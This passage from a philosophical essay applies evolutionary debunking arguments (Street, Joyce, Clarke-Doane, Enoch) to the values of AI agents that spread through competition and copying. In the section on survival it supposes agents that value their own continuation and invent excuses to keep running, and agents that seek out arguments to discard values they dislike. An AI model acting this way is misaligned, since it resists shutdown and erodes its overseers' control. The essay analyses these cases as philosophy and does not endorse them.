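Direct inheritance makes it easier to show that selection explains a particular judgement, but harder to show that selection has affected nearly everything an agent values. Street can make the broader claim about humans because selection worked on tendencies that underlie many of our judgements. Competition among AI agents might change a few commercially important beliefs and leave the rest unchanged.

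Street's argument requires a broad influence on our values. She says that one could build the same dilemma from any cause of our values, Darwinian or not, if its influence is extensive enough to threaten scepticism and there is a better explanation of our values than that we grasped the truth. A few rounds of selection on one rule would not meet the first condition, but long, unsupervised competition over most of what agents care about could.

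The argument doesn't require a Darwinian cause, so it also applies to values that spread by luck. For example, developers might copy the model that is best at programming, and that model might happen to value keeping agreements.

### Drifting towards Bermuda

The realist's first option is to deny any relation between selection and evaluative truth. Street compares letting selection shape our values, on this view, to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might get there, but only by luck, since the wind and tides don't depend on where the sailor wants to go.

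How much luck would be needed depends on how many values are at stake. If there are three possible views about keeping agreements (that it is required, forbidden or optional) and exactly one is correct, an agent that picks at random has a one in three chance of being right. With 50 independent questions of this sort, the chance of guessing more than half correctly is about 1 in 200, and the chance of guessing them all correctly is about 1 in $7\times10^{23}$. Real values are not independent, and nobody knows how to count the possibilities. But the calculation illustrates why Street's argument is about whole systems of values, since it would be very strange if natural selection had led us to most moral truths by accident, though unremarkable if it had led us to one.

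Street thinks it far-fetched that most human values are mistaken, so she treats this result as a reason to reject realism. Human observers of AI descendants have less reason to reject it, because they can easily believe that a billion trading agents are mostly wrong about what matters without giving up any of their own values. For these observers, the argument may be a stronger case against trusting the agents than against realism, though a realist would still have to explain why human values are any better. The agents themselves, like humans now, would have to doubt almost everything they care about if they accepted the result.

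### Two explanations of the same belief

Realists can instead say that selection and evaluative truth are related. Street thinks this option is more plausible, since we believe that many of our evolved values are true, and it would be odd if they were true by chance. The obvious explanation of the relation is the tracking account, which holds that the ability to recognise evaluative truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Derek Parfit suggested to her that evolution may have selected humans for responding to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed.

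Street's rival explanation is the adaptive link account. A reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling your hand away, and a Venus flytrap links an insect's touch to snapping shut. On this account, value judgements make the same kind of link, but more flexibly. When someone helps you, you see this as a reason to help them back, and so you do. The judgement helps you reproduce because of what it makes you do, whether or not it is true.

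An agent that believes in keeping agreements has to recognize when it has made one, know what it agreed to, and do what it promised. Its beliefs about what it agreed to need to be accurate, because an agent that misremembers its contracts will lose customers. Street's argument therefore does not undermine beliefs about what a contract says, just as it does not undermine beliefs about cliff edges. But the belief that agreements are binding will lead the agent to keep them whether or not the belief is true.

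Street argues that the adaptive link account is simpler, clearer and more informative. It is simpler because it does not need independent evaluative truths. The model of deal-making above does not need them either.

*Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* replies by pointing to another kind of simplicity, which is explaining more things in the same way. Realists can use tracking to explain both our moral attitudes and our attitudes about what we have reason to believe, while some anti-realists need a different account for each. However, a debunker could also extend the adaptive link account to reasons for belief. An agent that thinks it should trust signed records over rumours will do well because the records are more accurate, and we can explain this without adding a further truth about what it ought to trust.

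*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the common objection that Street's argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief, a result many philosophers find absurd. The claim that what we should believe depends on our attitudes is harder to accept than the same claim about what we should do. Street accepts that her argument extends this far, but people who don't will want to know where it stops applying.

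Street finds the realist account unclear because realists have not said how grasping evaluative truths would help anyone reproduce. Some truths are useless to know. Most animals, for example, would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the necessary organs would use energy. An AI agent would similarly have to spend computing time on a faculty for detecting moral truth, which would be wasted unless the faculty changed what the agent did. Even then, the agent's success would depend on whether the new behaviour was useful, and a false belief that produced the same behaviour would be just as useful.

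Realists who think that evaluative facts are a kind of natural fact have a stronger reply. They could say, for example, that an agreement is binding when keeping it leaves both sides better off. Agents could learn to detect that, and they would profit from it because satisfied partners come back. Street replies that this leaves a similar problem unsolved. Another lineage might think that an agreement is binding when it adds to the lineage's resources, and agents could learn to detect that too. The realist has to explain how selection would help agents identify the *right* natural fact, an ability that seems even less useful than detecting moral truth directly.

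Finally, she argues that the adaptive link account explains more about which values we have. Humans tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. That makes sense if the tendency directed help towards relatives and people who would return it, but most realists don't think it reflects a moral truth. Similarly, AI agents might keep agreements with publicly rated agents but feel no obligation to unrated ones. The adaptive link account would predict this exception, because an unrated agent can't damage anyone's reputation. A realist would have to call the exception a mistake and explain it another way.

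Not everyone thinks that tracking has lost. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are all flawed, so that realists can resist the dilemma. For AI descendants, a successful tracking account would have to identify some point at which the truth about agreements made a difference to which agents spread. The most promising candidate is a human breeder with good moral judgement. In a market without one, it is hard to see what could do the job. (Street also claims that tracking is the only relation a realist can assert. Defenders of third-factor replies deny this, because they think that something else could explain both the beliefs and their truth.)

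### Values that someone chose for a reason

An AI lineage, unlike human evolution, might begin with someone choosing values. Boudry and Friederich stress that AI systems are usually selected by intelligent people who can plan ahead. A developer might think carefully about promises, conclude that breaking them wrongs the people who rely on them, and train the first agent of a lineage to believe this. The explanation of that agent's belief would then include a moral reason.

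A debunker can respond by asking where the developer's moral views came from, which turns the argument back on humans. Another response concerns only the AI lineage. Suppose 20 firms release agents with 20 different codes of conduct, each carefully thought out. After many generations of competition, only one code is left, because it suited the market best. The firm that wrote it need not have reasoned any better than the other 19. Its reasons explain why the code existed, but not why every remaining agent follows it.

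Street says that selection explains why a tendency is widespread in a population, not why a particular individual has a particular attitude. An individual agent's belief could therefore have a respectable origin even if competition explains why almost all agents share it. The debunker's case is stronger if competition also changed the belief, keeping some revisions and eliminating others until the belief no longer resembled what the developer intended.

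AI descendants may also be unpersuaded by their makers' reasons. Dale and Saad point out that AI systems will know that humans helped choose their first values. They will also know that humans are products of natural selection, often reason badly, and often influence others' values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. People who had a strict religious or political upbringing sometimes reject what they were taught for similar reasons. An agent that examined its lineage records might trust what its makers contributed to its values no more than what the market contributed.

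### Can reflection correct the course?

One reply to Street's dilemma is that humans may have corrected their evolved values by thinking about them. McKay discusses a strong version of this reply by William FitzPatrick. If you ask people why the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong, they will say that it is cruel, unjust and demeaning. FitzPatrick thinks these people believe it is wrong because they have recognised what makes it wrong. An AI descendant could similarly say that it believes in keeping agreements because it sees that breaking them betrays a partner who relied on it.

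Some human beliefs look more like products of reflection than of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* cites the beliefs that we should impoverish ourselves to help distant strangers and that we should stop having children. It is hard to see how selection could have favoured either belief.

Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she objects that we can assess some values only by relying on others. If nearly all of them are off track, we are sorting through "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". McKay compares this to the position of a scientist whose assistants have handed over bad data, which more careful thought won't make accurate. He accepts that reflection can put some distance between people and their evolved intuitions, but he doesn't think it can make people independent of them.

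An agent wondering whether to keep an agreement that has become expensive might consult its other values and find that honesty, fairness and concern for its partner all favour keeping it. This is less reassuring if the agent learns that it has all these values because agents with them won repeat business. The values may favour the same choice only because the same market produced them.

Street's answer applies even to an agent that reasons far better than any human, if the agent's starting values have no relation to the truth. Suppose it can consult 101 independent intuitions on a yes-or-no moral question, and it goes with the majority. If each intuition has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has a 50 per cent chance, the majority will be right only half the time, however many intuitions the agent consults. This example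 gives no extra reason to think that starting values are unrelated to the truth. If selection left agents with even a few values that are better than chance, very capable agents might get a long way by reflecting on them. (They would get less far if their intuitions shared the same errors, which is likely if they all come from one ancestor.) Street also distinguishes ethics from science in this way, because she thinks our starting beliefs in science were not mostly wrong.

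An agent with good lineage records could instead work out which of its values competition produced, set them aside, and reason from the rest. This might work after a short period of competition, but after a long one there may be little left to reason from. The agent's existing values will also influence which of them it investigates. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system could seek out debunking arguments to change values it would prefer not to have. An agent that found its agreements burdensome might closely study how it came to value keeping them and never look into why it wants to grow.

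There is a further difficulty that humans mostly don't face. If a person decides on reflection that they should make some costly sacrifice, their children don't inherit the conclusion genetically, so natural selection can't act on it directly. But a software agent can pass its conclusions on to its copies. Suppose some agents conclude that they should keep agreements even when nobody could catch them breaking one, and that this belief costs them a fraction $s$ of their copies in each generation. Suppose also that a fraction $m$ of the agents without the belief work it out for themselves in each generation. If $m$ is smaller than $s$, the share of agents with the belief settles at

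$$\frac{m}{s}.$$

If the belief puts its holders at a 10 per cent disadvantage, it ends up in half the population when 5 per cent of non-holders rediscover it each generation, and in a tenth when only 1 per cent do. If 10 per cent or more rediscover it, it spreads to everyone. So good reasoners could keep a disadvantageous moral belief alive, but they would have to keep rediscovering it as fast as competition removed it. The same formula applies to a tempting mistake, so the belief's survival wouldn't show that it was true.

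### Moral truth as a side effect

Humans can do astrophysics because they have more general abilities that were useful for other things, not because being good at astrophysics helped their ancestors have more children. Perhaps we can grasp evaluative truths for a similar reason, in which case selection didn't need to favour that ability directly.

Street replies that the same dilemma applies to the useful ability. If that ability had nothing to do with evaluative truth, it would be a remarkable fluke that it let us grasp such truths. Grasping them presumably takes a complex and specialised ability, and abilities like that don't appear by accident. Nobody would suggest that the human eye, in its present form, is a side effect of selection for something else. If the useful ability already included some basic grasp of evaluative truth, the realist has to explain how selection produced that grasp,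 which leads back to the tracking account.

The by-product reply looks stronger for AI agents in one respect. Developers and customers want agents that can reason about almost anything, which explains why general reasoning would spread. The dispute is about whether moral knowledge requires more than general reasoning. Street's comparison with the eye assumes that it does, but a realist who thinks ethics is like mathematics will say that it doesn't. Sekatskaya thinks that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI systems will come to share moral values, whether or not the designers intended it.

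It is difficult to get from general reasoning to a moral conclusion. A good reasoner can work out that if every agent broke its agreements whenever doing so benefited it, nobody would make agreements and everyone would be worse off. But an agent could accept this and still break an agreement today, when one more breach will make no difference. To conclude that it ought to keep the agreement, it needs a further premise, such as that it shouldn't make an exception of itself. The by-product reply works if any sufficiently good reasoner would see that this premise is true. But if the premise seems obvious only to agents whose ancestors benefited from believing it, the reply has the same problem as the appeal to reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related worry about the comparison with mathematics, namely that moral reasoning depends more on intuition, even for deciding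 which premises to accept.

Even if the by-product reply works, an agent could be justified in believing that it should keep its agreements and still not care about keeping them. People who hope that superintelligent AI will be good also need to assume that any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the objective morality must act on it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) calls this disputed view moral internalism.

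Researchers might at least be able to test the reply with AI agents. They could breed some lineages in markets where keeping agreements is profitable and others in markets where it isn't, and then let the agents reflect. If agents from both kinds of market came to believe in keeping agreements, that would be hard to explain with the adaptive link account. But the agents might all have learned this belief from human writing, which is full of praise for people who keep their word. To rule this out, researchers would have to train some lineages without such writing, and it may be hard to remove it without also removing much of what makes the agents good at reasoning.

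## Does a value lose its justification because it spread by copying?

Street's dilemma is an argument against moral realism, whereas Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), uses evolution to attack the justification of ordinary people's moral beliefs. He thinks scientists can explain where these beliefs came from without stating, implying or assuming that any of them is true. He concludes that "we have no grounds one way or another for maintaining these beliefs". If the same reasoning applies to AI descendants, an agent that learns why its values spread should stop trusting them until it finds other support for them.

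### The belief pill

Joyce asks us to imagine one pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. Suppose you have always believed that he lost, and then discover beyond any doubt that you believe it because someone once slipped you the second pill. Joyce thinks this discovery should undermine your confidence, even though Napoleon did lose. It takes away your reason for the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

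On Joyce's account, evolution gave humans the capacity to think in moral terms. Sinclair points out in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* that this capacity can't by itself explain any particular moral judgement. Joyce answers this kind of worry by imagining another pill that makes you form beliefs about Napoleon, while random triggers in your surroundings determine which ones. If the triggers have nothing to do with Napoleon, these beliefs are no more trustworthy than those produced by the first pill.

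For AI agents, the belief pill is close to an ordinary engineering procedure. Suppose a firm finds that customers prefer agents that think agreements are binding, and it retrains an agent until the agent thinks so. If the agent learns of this, it is in much the same position as the person who took the pill. But a copy of that agent never went through the retraining. It has held the belief from the start because its predecessor held it, and copying is less obviously like taking a pill.

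Joyce's argument also needs a premise linking "we can explain this belief without assuming that it is true" to "this belief is unjustified". Sinclair shows that the simplest such premise is false. You are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why you believe it. We can also explain a belief by citing the relevant fact under another name. Jo may believe that the water in the pipes has frozen because the H<sub>2</sub>O there has frozen. Similarly, an AI agent might think it wrong to break an agreement because its partner would lose money. If that loss makes the breach wrong, the agent is responding to the right thing, even though we never mention wrongness when we explain its belief.

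A debunker can fall back on the weaker claim that nobody has a plausible account of how moral truths help to explain moral beliefs. Sinclair replies that we can't judge this claim without assuming something about what moral truths are like. Suppose you learn that a pill gave you the concept of X, and you know nothing else about X. You can't conclude that your beliefs about X are unconnected to the truth, because X might be one of the pill's ingredients. We draw that conclusion about Napoleon only because we already know that he was a man who had nothing to do with the pill.

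So it matters what the two sides may assume. When we explain how people see boulders, we assume that boulders and eyes exist. If we may likewise assume that goodness has something to do with wellbeing, we can begin to explain how people detect goodness. Debunkers who want to rule out this assumption need a separate argument, and Joyce offers several. But an argument strong enough to show that there are no moral truths to detect would already undermine moral beliefs, so the appeal to evolution would add nothing. Sinclair therefore calls debunking arguments like Joyce's "dialectically ineffective".

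This seems right about what the origin of a belief can show by itself. But letting someone start from moral assumptions is generous. Sinclair agrees that we shouldn't let a friend who claims to talk to ghosts assume that an aunt's ghost lives in the attic. An agent that loves growth could assume that growth is good and then explain that it detects goodness by reading its own accounts. That explanation would be coherent, but few people would think it vindicated the agent.

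Christopher Toner raises a different objection, that a morality can outgrow its origin. Even if the moral sense is a biological adaptation, it may serve purposes that have little to do with reproduction in a developed morality such as Aristotle's ethics of human flourishing. We would then have to judge that morality by moral arguments, whatever produced our capacity to make them. AI descendants could similarly begin with a rule about agreements, which won repeat business, and develop it into a full account of what agents owe to anyone who relies on them. But competition would tend to remove the parts of that account that lost business, as it would with other conclusions that agents reach by reflection.

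### What selection explains

The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a classroom where every child reads at a third-grade level because the school admits only children who do. The admission rule explains why the room contains no weaker readers. It doesn't explain how any of the children learned to read. Sober thinks natural selection is like the admission rule. On this view, as *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) puts it, selection cannot explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than different ones.

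Philosophers of biology still dispute whether natural selection explains why an individual has a particular trait (McLoone 2022, *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope*). On Sober's view, selection explains only why many people share a belief. This matters to debunkers because they compare evolved beliefs to a belief caused by a pill, and the pill explains why *you* believe that Napoleon lost. Mogensen (2016), in *Do evolutionary debunking arguments rest on a mistake about evolutionary explanations?*, objected that debunkers take for granted that Sober is wrong.

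*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that debunkers face a problem even if Sober is wrong. If selection explains your beliefs at all, it does so by explaining how such beliefs became common, unlike a pill that directly causes a belief in whoever swallows it. And if other moral beliefs had been fitter, different people would have been born to hold them. Darwin imagined people raised like hive-bees who thought it a duty to kill their brothers. Those people would not have been us, so they are no evidence that any of us could have thought the same.

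Much of this carries over to exact copying. An agent believes that agreements are binding because its predecessor did, and so on back to an agent that somebody trained. Competition removed the agents that believed otherwise, but it didn't change any agent's beliefs. But the argument about different people is weaker for software, because if the market had favoured breaking agreements, a developer might have retrained the agent instead of replacing it. It may be unclear whether the result would be the same agent with a new value or a new agent, but it would be odd if the belief's justification depended on the answer.

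Selection explains more when it has built up a trait in small steps. Karen Neander, who disagrees with Sober, uses the example of the opposable thumb. You have one because your parents did, and they inherited theirs from their parents. But mutations in your ancestors shaped that thumb, and nearly all of them made it more opposable. Mutations are random, so we need selection to explain why these ones accumulated. A rule about agreements could develop in the same way if developers kept each small revision that raised sales. The agent would have the rule because its predecessor did, but only selection would explain why there was a rule with exactly those exceptions to pass on. That history seems relevant to whether the agent should trust the exceptions.

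An explanation of why a value spread leaves room for other causes of people holding it. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, illustrates this with a story about Giol, a spear-maker on an island of warring societies. Giol changes the shape of a spearpoint because he finds the new shape beautiful, and it is also unusually deadly. His people conquer the island, and ten generations later everyone there uses the spearpoint. The design spread because it was deadly, but craftsmen still make it because they find it beautiful. An anthropologist who knew why the design had spread could not conclude that its beauty plays no part in why craftsmen make it.

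Biologists call the causes at work within an organism's own lifetime "proximate" and those in its evolutionary history "ultimate". Mogensen thinks that many debunkers confuse the two. They show that moral truth played no part in making a belief advantageous, and infer that it plays no part in why people now hold the belief. He cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that a capacity to recognise ethical truths might spread because ethical behaviour is useful, while each person behaves ethically because they recognise those truths. An AI agent might likewise keep its word because it works out each time that a partner is relying on it, even if agents that reason this way became common through competition.

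Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, accept the distinction but think debunking arguments survive it. We inherit our ways of forming beliefs, so facts about what shaped our ancestors are evidence about how our own minds work. They give the example of the Swainson's thrush, which migrates between North America and Central and South America. If it evolved this habit when the difference in climate was much smaller, it probably responds to the climate itself rather than following a fixed instruction to fly south. Similarly, if selection gave our ancestors no ability to track moral truth, we probably don't have one either.

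The strength of this evidence depends on how flexible the inherited trait is. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but it grows about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and 750 at 30°C. Levy and Levy think people could be similarly flexible, revising their judgements towards the truth in the right surroundings. For AI agents, experiments could partly settle the matter. To test whether an agent keeps agreements because partners rely on them, researchers can give it agreements nobody relies on and see what it does. They would learn more about the agent's present reasons from this than from its ancestors' sales.

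### Does a copy inherit its predecessor's reasons?

Someone who worked through a proof years ago and has forgotten every step may still be justified in believing the theorem. On a common view, memory preserves a belief's justification along with the belief. An exact copy of an agent has everything its predecessor had stored, and it would be strange if the copy had no reason to believe anything. The copy never did the reasoning itself, but this needn't matter, because students justifiably believe theorems that only other people have proved.

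Even if copies inherit justification, copying can't create any. If a founder settled a moral question by tossing a coin, a million descendants with the same belief are no better justified than it was. A lineage can also lose justification through small copying errors. If each copying has a 2 per cent chance of altering the agent's belief about agreements, the chance that the founder's version survives 50 copyings unaltered is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent. The founder's reasons may not support an altered version, even though an agent that holds it may feel just as sure.

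Suppose that copying is perfect and that the founder of a successful lineage thought hard about its values. Its descendants can say that they hold their values because an ancestor reasoned carefully. As the example of the 20 firms showed, this gives the values little support if the founders of rival lineages were just as careful. To judge how much support the ancestor's reasoning provides, we also need to know how the founders of the lineages that disappeared reasoned.

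### A model of truth and copying

A made-up model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are two rival values, one true and one false. At the start, 70 per cent of agents have reasoned their way to the true one and 30 per cent to the false one. After that nobody reconsiders, and every copy is exact. The equation for differential copying then gives the share of agents that hold the true value:

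| Which value copies 10% more per round | Start | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The false value | 70% | 47% | 2% |
| The true value | 70% | 86% | more than 99% |
| One or the other, with equal chances | 70% | 67% on average | 51% on average |

The last row averages the two rows above it and describes selection that doesn't depend on which value is true. The founders were right 70 per cent of the time, but after 50 rounds, an observer who picks an agent at random without knowing which value had the advantage has little more than an even chance of picking one that holds the true value. Selection has removed almost all the benefit of the founders' reasoning, although no agent has made a mistake since the start.

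Agents with fast-spreading values are the most likely to exist later, so one of these agents can't safely argue that its founder had a 70 per cent chance of being right and that nothing afterwards could change this. If the false value had the advantage, 98 per cent of the agents that could make this argument after 50 rounds would hold the false value.

The result is worse with more candidates. Suppose there are ten values, exactly one of them true, and each spreads at a different rate unrelated to its truth. In a very large population, the fastest-spreading value eventually takes over, however few agents held it at first. The true value has a one in ten chance of being the fastest, and so of taking over, whether 10 per cent or 91 per cent of the founders held it.

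Under the simple model of random drift described earlier, a true value that 70 per cent of agents held at first would prevail 70 per cent of the time. Drift doesn't favour true values any more than selection does, but unlike selection, it preserves on average what the founders knew. If the founders reasoned well, a debunker who can't show that competition favoured a value, and so attributes its spread to luck, has a weaker case.

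*The Real Problem* makes an objection that at first seems to contradict the model. Learning that a drawn card is a heart shouldn't make you less confident that it is an ace, because a card's suit has nothing to do with its rank. Similarly, if a value's fitness has nothing to do with its truth, learning that it is fit shouldn't make you less confident that it is true.

The objection that a value can keep its justification after spreading by copying is correct, and it is consistent with the model. Suppose an agent knows that 70 per cent of the founders chose its value, and that founders tend to be right. Learning that this value also spread fastest gives the agent no reason to change its mind. Selection instead destroys the evidence we would normally get from counting how many agents hold the value today. After a long competition, a value with nearly universal support may have started with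 70 per cent of the founders or with 1 per cent. Good lineage records could recover the lost evidence, but only if they showed what the founders concluded, including those whose lineages died out.

### Sensitivity and safety

Epistemologists have two tests that might say more exactly what is wrong with a belief that has a bad origin. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, define them as follows:

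- A belief is *sensitive* if, had it been false, the believer would not still have held it using the same method.
- A belief is *safe* if the believer could not easily have formed a false belief about this question, or one similar enough to it, using the same method.

The references to a method are needed for cases like that of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is healthy. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him at home and told her he was well, and she would have believed them. Her belief is still sensitive because she formed it by looking at him. Safety has to cover similar questions because a bad method can get one answer right. An unreliable rule for working out tips might give the correct tip on $9.98, but it would be unwise to trust it.

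The belief caused by the Waterloo pill fails the sensitivity test, since you would have believed that Napoleon lost even if he had won. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022) quotes another of Joyce's examples that fails the same test, in which a paranoid man would think that Sally was out to get him whatever she did. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a pill that causes beliefs that fail the safety test instead. It unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite, so anyone who took it could easily have formed the opposite belief.

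Debunkers often say that moral beliefs are insensitive, meaning that we would hold them even if they were false. Michael Ruse imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality, and says that people in both would have the same moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, replies that there is probably no such pair of worlds. Most philosophers think that basic moral truths, such as that a certain kind of act is wrong, could not have been otherwise. On the standard reading of "if it had been false", a belief in such a truth passes the sensitivity test automatically, because there is no possible situation in which it is false.

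This can look like a trick, because we can still ask what people would have believed if cruelty had not been wrong, even if that situation is impossible. Clarke-Doane answers that many respectable beliefs would fail this version of the test. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had not made up a chair, we would still have thought they did, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that there are chairs.

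Beliefs about particular people and acts could be false if ordinary facts were different, but many of them are sensitive, meaning that we would not hold them if they were false. Mogensen's example is the belief that Muammar Gaddafi was evil. In the nearest situation where he was not evil, he might have devoted his life to child literacy and never ruled Libya, and then we would not think him evil. The sensitivity test may also be too strict. If you leave ice outside on a hot day, you are justified in believing an hour later that it has melted, even though you would still believe this if the heat had somehow not reached it.

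Clarke-Doane argues that if evolution made our basic moral beliefs inevitable, that helps to make them safe, meaning that we could not easily have been wrong. If basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, a true belief in one is unsafe only if we could easily have believed something else. But debunkers often suggest that evolution was bound to give us roughly the moral beliefs we have. If they are right, our basic moral beliefs are safe as long as they are true.

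Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle, Modal Security, that would make this a full reply. It holds that evidence can undermine a belief, without showing it to be false, only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. If this is true, and evolution gives us no such reason, then evolution doesn't undermine our basic moral beliefs. *Debunking epistemic achievement and undermining defeat* (2022) rejects the principle, arguing that it is false if knowledge is an achievement that comes from a believer's intellectual virtues. On that view, a belief could be safe and sensitive but not to the believer's credit, and learning this could undermine the belief.

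Researchers could run some of these tests on AI lineages. To check whether an agent's judgement that it must keep a particular agreement is sensitive to the facts, they could have the partner release the agent from it and see whether the judgement changes. But they could not use this method to test the general belief that agreements are binding, because no experiment can change the basic moral truths.

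Safety depends on how easily the competition could have gone another way. In the earlier model of deals, keeping agreements was the better strategy when the chance of another deal was above 0.4. If the actual chance was 0.41, slightly less repeat business would have produced agents with the opposite belief, so the belief is unsafe even if it is true. If the chance was 0.9, it would have taken a much larger drop in repeat business. Researchers could also test safety by rerunning a lineage from the same founders many times. The argument that the agents could easily have believed something else would be weak if 97 runs in 100 ended with the same belief, and much stronger if only 60 did.

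The verdict also depends on how we describe the agent's method. If the method is "believe whatever your predecessor believed", then agents in other lineages use it to reach opposite conclusions, and it looks as unsafe as the bad rule for tips. It may look quite safe if we describe it as "inherit beliefs from this lineage". Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that philosophers have no settled way to choose between such descriptions. They point out that this makes it hard to construct a counterexample to Modal Security, but it also makes it hard to be sure that an inherited value passes the test.

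Suppose a value does pass, because it would have won in every rerun. This shows only that the belief is safe *if* it is true, so an outside observer who doesn't know whether it is true learns little. The argument works equally well for a lineage that was bound to end up loving growth and for one that was bound to end up keeping its word. This is no objection to Clarke-Doane and Baras, whose principle is about when evidence takes away a justification that a believer already has. The principle might allow an agent with good inherited reasons to keep its confidence, but it gives humans no reason to share that confidence if they have none of their own.

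## Could the goodness of survival rescue the values that survive?

A value could win every rerun of a competition and still be false, so a moral realist who wants to defend the values of AI descendants needs some reason to think that competition tends to favour true values. The philosopher David Enoch has offered such a reason for humans. He suggests that survival is good, so beliefs that evolved because they helped our ancestors survive are likely to point us towards something good.

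### The third-factor reply

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that the strongest challenge to realism is to explain a correlation. Realists think that our normative beliefs (beliefs about what is good, or what we have reason to do) often match the normative truths. But Enoch's kind of realist thinks that our beliefs don't make these truths true, and that the truths cause nothing, including our beliefs. The match then looks like a coincidence. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, traces the challenge to the philosophy of mathematics, where Hartry Field raised it about numbers. Field compared the realist to someone who claims that almost all their beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true, although nothing connects those beliefs to what happens there.

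Two things can go together because a third thing explains both. *The Trouble About Moral Facts* (Scarfone 2018) repeats an example of Enoch's. Suppose people who arouse strong affection also tend to have a poor sense of time. Neither trait causes the other. The explanation might be that many of them are young children, who are cute and bad at keeping time.

A third-factor reply explains the match between beliefs and truths in the same way:

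1. Some fact C helps to explain why selection favoured certain evaluative beliefs.
2. C also explains why many of those beliefs are true, or at least supports their truth.
3. The beliefs and the truths therefore tend to agree, although neither explains the other.

A variation on Joyce's belief pill shows why this would help. *A Defence of the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* (Ip 2020) describes Erik Wielenberg's idea of a pill that makes Mario believe France won the 2018 World Cup and also reaches back in time to make France win it. When Mario finds out about the pill, he learns what caused his belief but gets no reason to doubt it. Defenders of third-factor replies think evolution is more like this pill than like Joyce's.

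In Enoch's version, C is the goodness of survival. Evolution "aims" at survival in the loose sense of favouring traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. If survival is at least somewhat good, evolution has pushed us towards beliefs that promote something good. For example, people who think pain is bad avoid injuries that might kill them, and societies that condemn wanton killing lose fewer members to it.

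Enoch needs only a weak correlation, and he doesn't claim that survival is always good or that it outweighs everything else. Scarfone explains that a weak correlation is enough because Enoch thinks reasoning can improve on beliefs that start out roughly right, for instance by removing inconsistencies and arbitrary distinctions. In the earlier example of an agent that consults 101 intuitions, reflection helps only if the intuitions are better than chance, and Enoch offers a reason to think that they are.

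Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, finds Enoch's whole account incredible. In Enoch's view, survival happens to be good, but that isn't why evolution favours it. Lenman calls this a "happy cosmic coincidence". Enoch admits that some luck remains, but his account replaces many coincidences with one. He also doubts that evolution could have favoured anything else.

That last point is weaker for AI agents, because breeders can make copying depend on almost anything. Agents that marketers have bred to hold people's attention, for example, may believe that holding attention is good in itself. But the goodness of survival supports only the claim that holding attention is useful to an agent that wants to be copied.

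The same gap appears in Enoch's example of pain. If survival is good and avoiding pain helps us survive, then avoiding pain is useful. But most people think pain is bad in itself, even when someone is certain to die within the hour and avoiding pain can no longer help them survive. So the reply more easily explains why it was good for our ancestors to have this belief than why the belief is true.

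### What would count as survival?

An animal's survival is usually a simple matter, since there is one body and it is either alive or dead. For a software agent, "survival" could refer to a running instance (one copy of the agent at work on some machine), to the lineage, or to the number of copies. These can come apart:

| What happens | Running instances | Lineage | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
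| Someone deletes one of 1,000 identical copies | One ends | Continues | Falls by 1 |
| Someone pauses every copy | All stop | Can resume | Unchanged |
| Someone merges two different agents into one | Both may end | Both continue, in a sense | Falls by 1 |
| Someone makes 1,000 more copies | None ends | Continues | Rises by 1,000 |

The first case is the survival of running instances. Two kinds of agent might each be able to finish a job in an hour. The first kind then stops, while the second kind values its own continuation and finds excuses to run for another hour. On the same hardware, the first kind finishes twice as many jobs, so firms copy it, and competition spreads the belief that being switched off is no great loss. If the survival of each instance is good, competition has favoured a false belief, which is the opposite of what Enoch needs. But whether competition favours the survival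 of instances depends on who controls the off switch. It could favour survival in cases like Hendrycks's example of a firm that keeps an agent because it has become too entangled to remove.

It is also unclear how good it is for an instance to survive when 999 others are just like it. Deleting one halfway through a conversation destroys its memory of that conversation, but another copy can do everything else it would have done. An agent that someone pauses, stores for a century and then restarts seems to have survived, but if nobody ever restarts it, it is hard to say how good its survival as a file is. Survival may be good mainly because it makes other good things possible, and an agent that never runs again can't do or enjoy anything.

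The survival of a lineage is more like the survival of a species or a family. Few people think it matters in itself whether a surname dies out, as long as the people who would have carried it live well under other names. A lineage can also survive while its values change completely. If a lineage of careful doctors gradually turns into swindlers, the first doctors have little reason to welcome its survival.

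The premise is least plausible when applied to the number of copies, which is what competition most directly rewards. In *Is Biology a Normative Science?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn imagines a species in which some members lose consciousness at a certain age and carry on as zombies, which frees resources for reproduction. Biologically they are a great success, but in McGinn's view their lives have lost whatever value they had. Something similar could happen to AI agents if versions without experiences needed fewer resources to run. More successful lineages might then have less in them for anyone to value.

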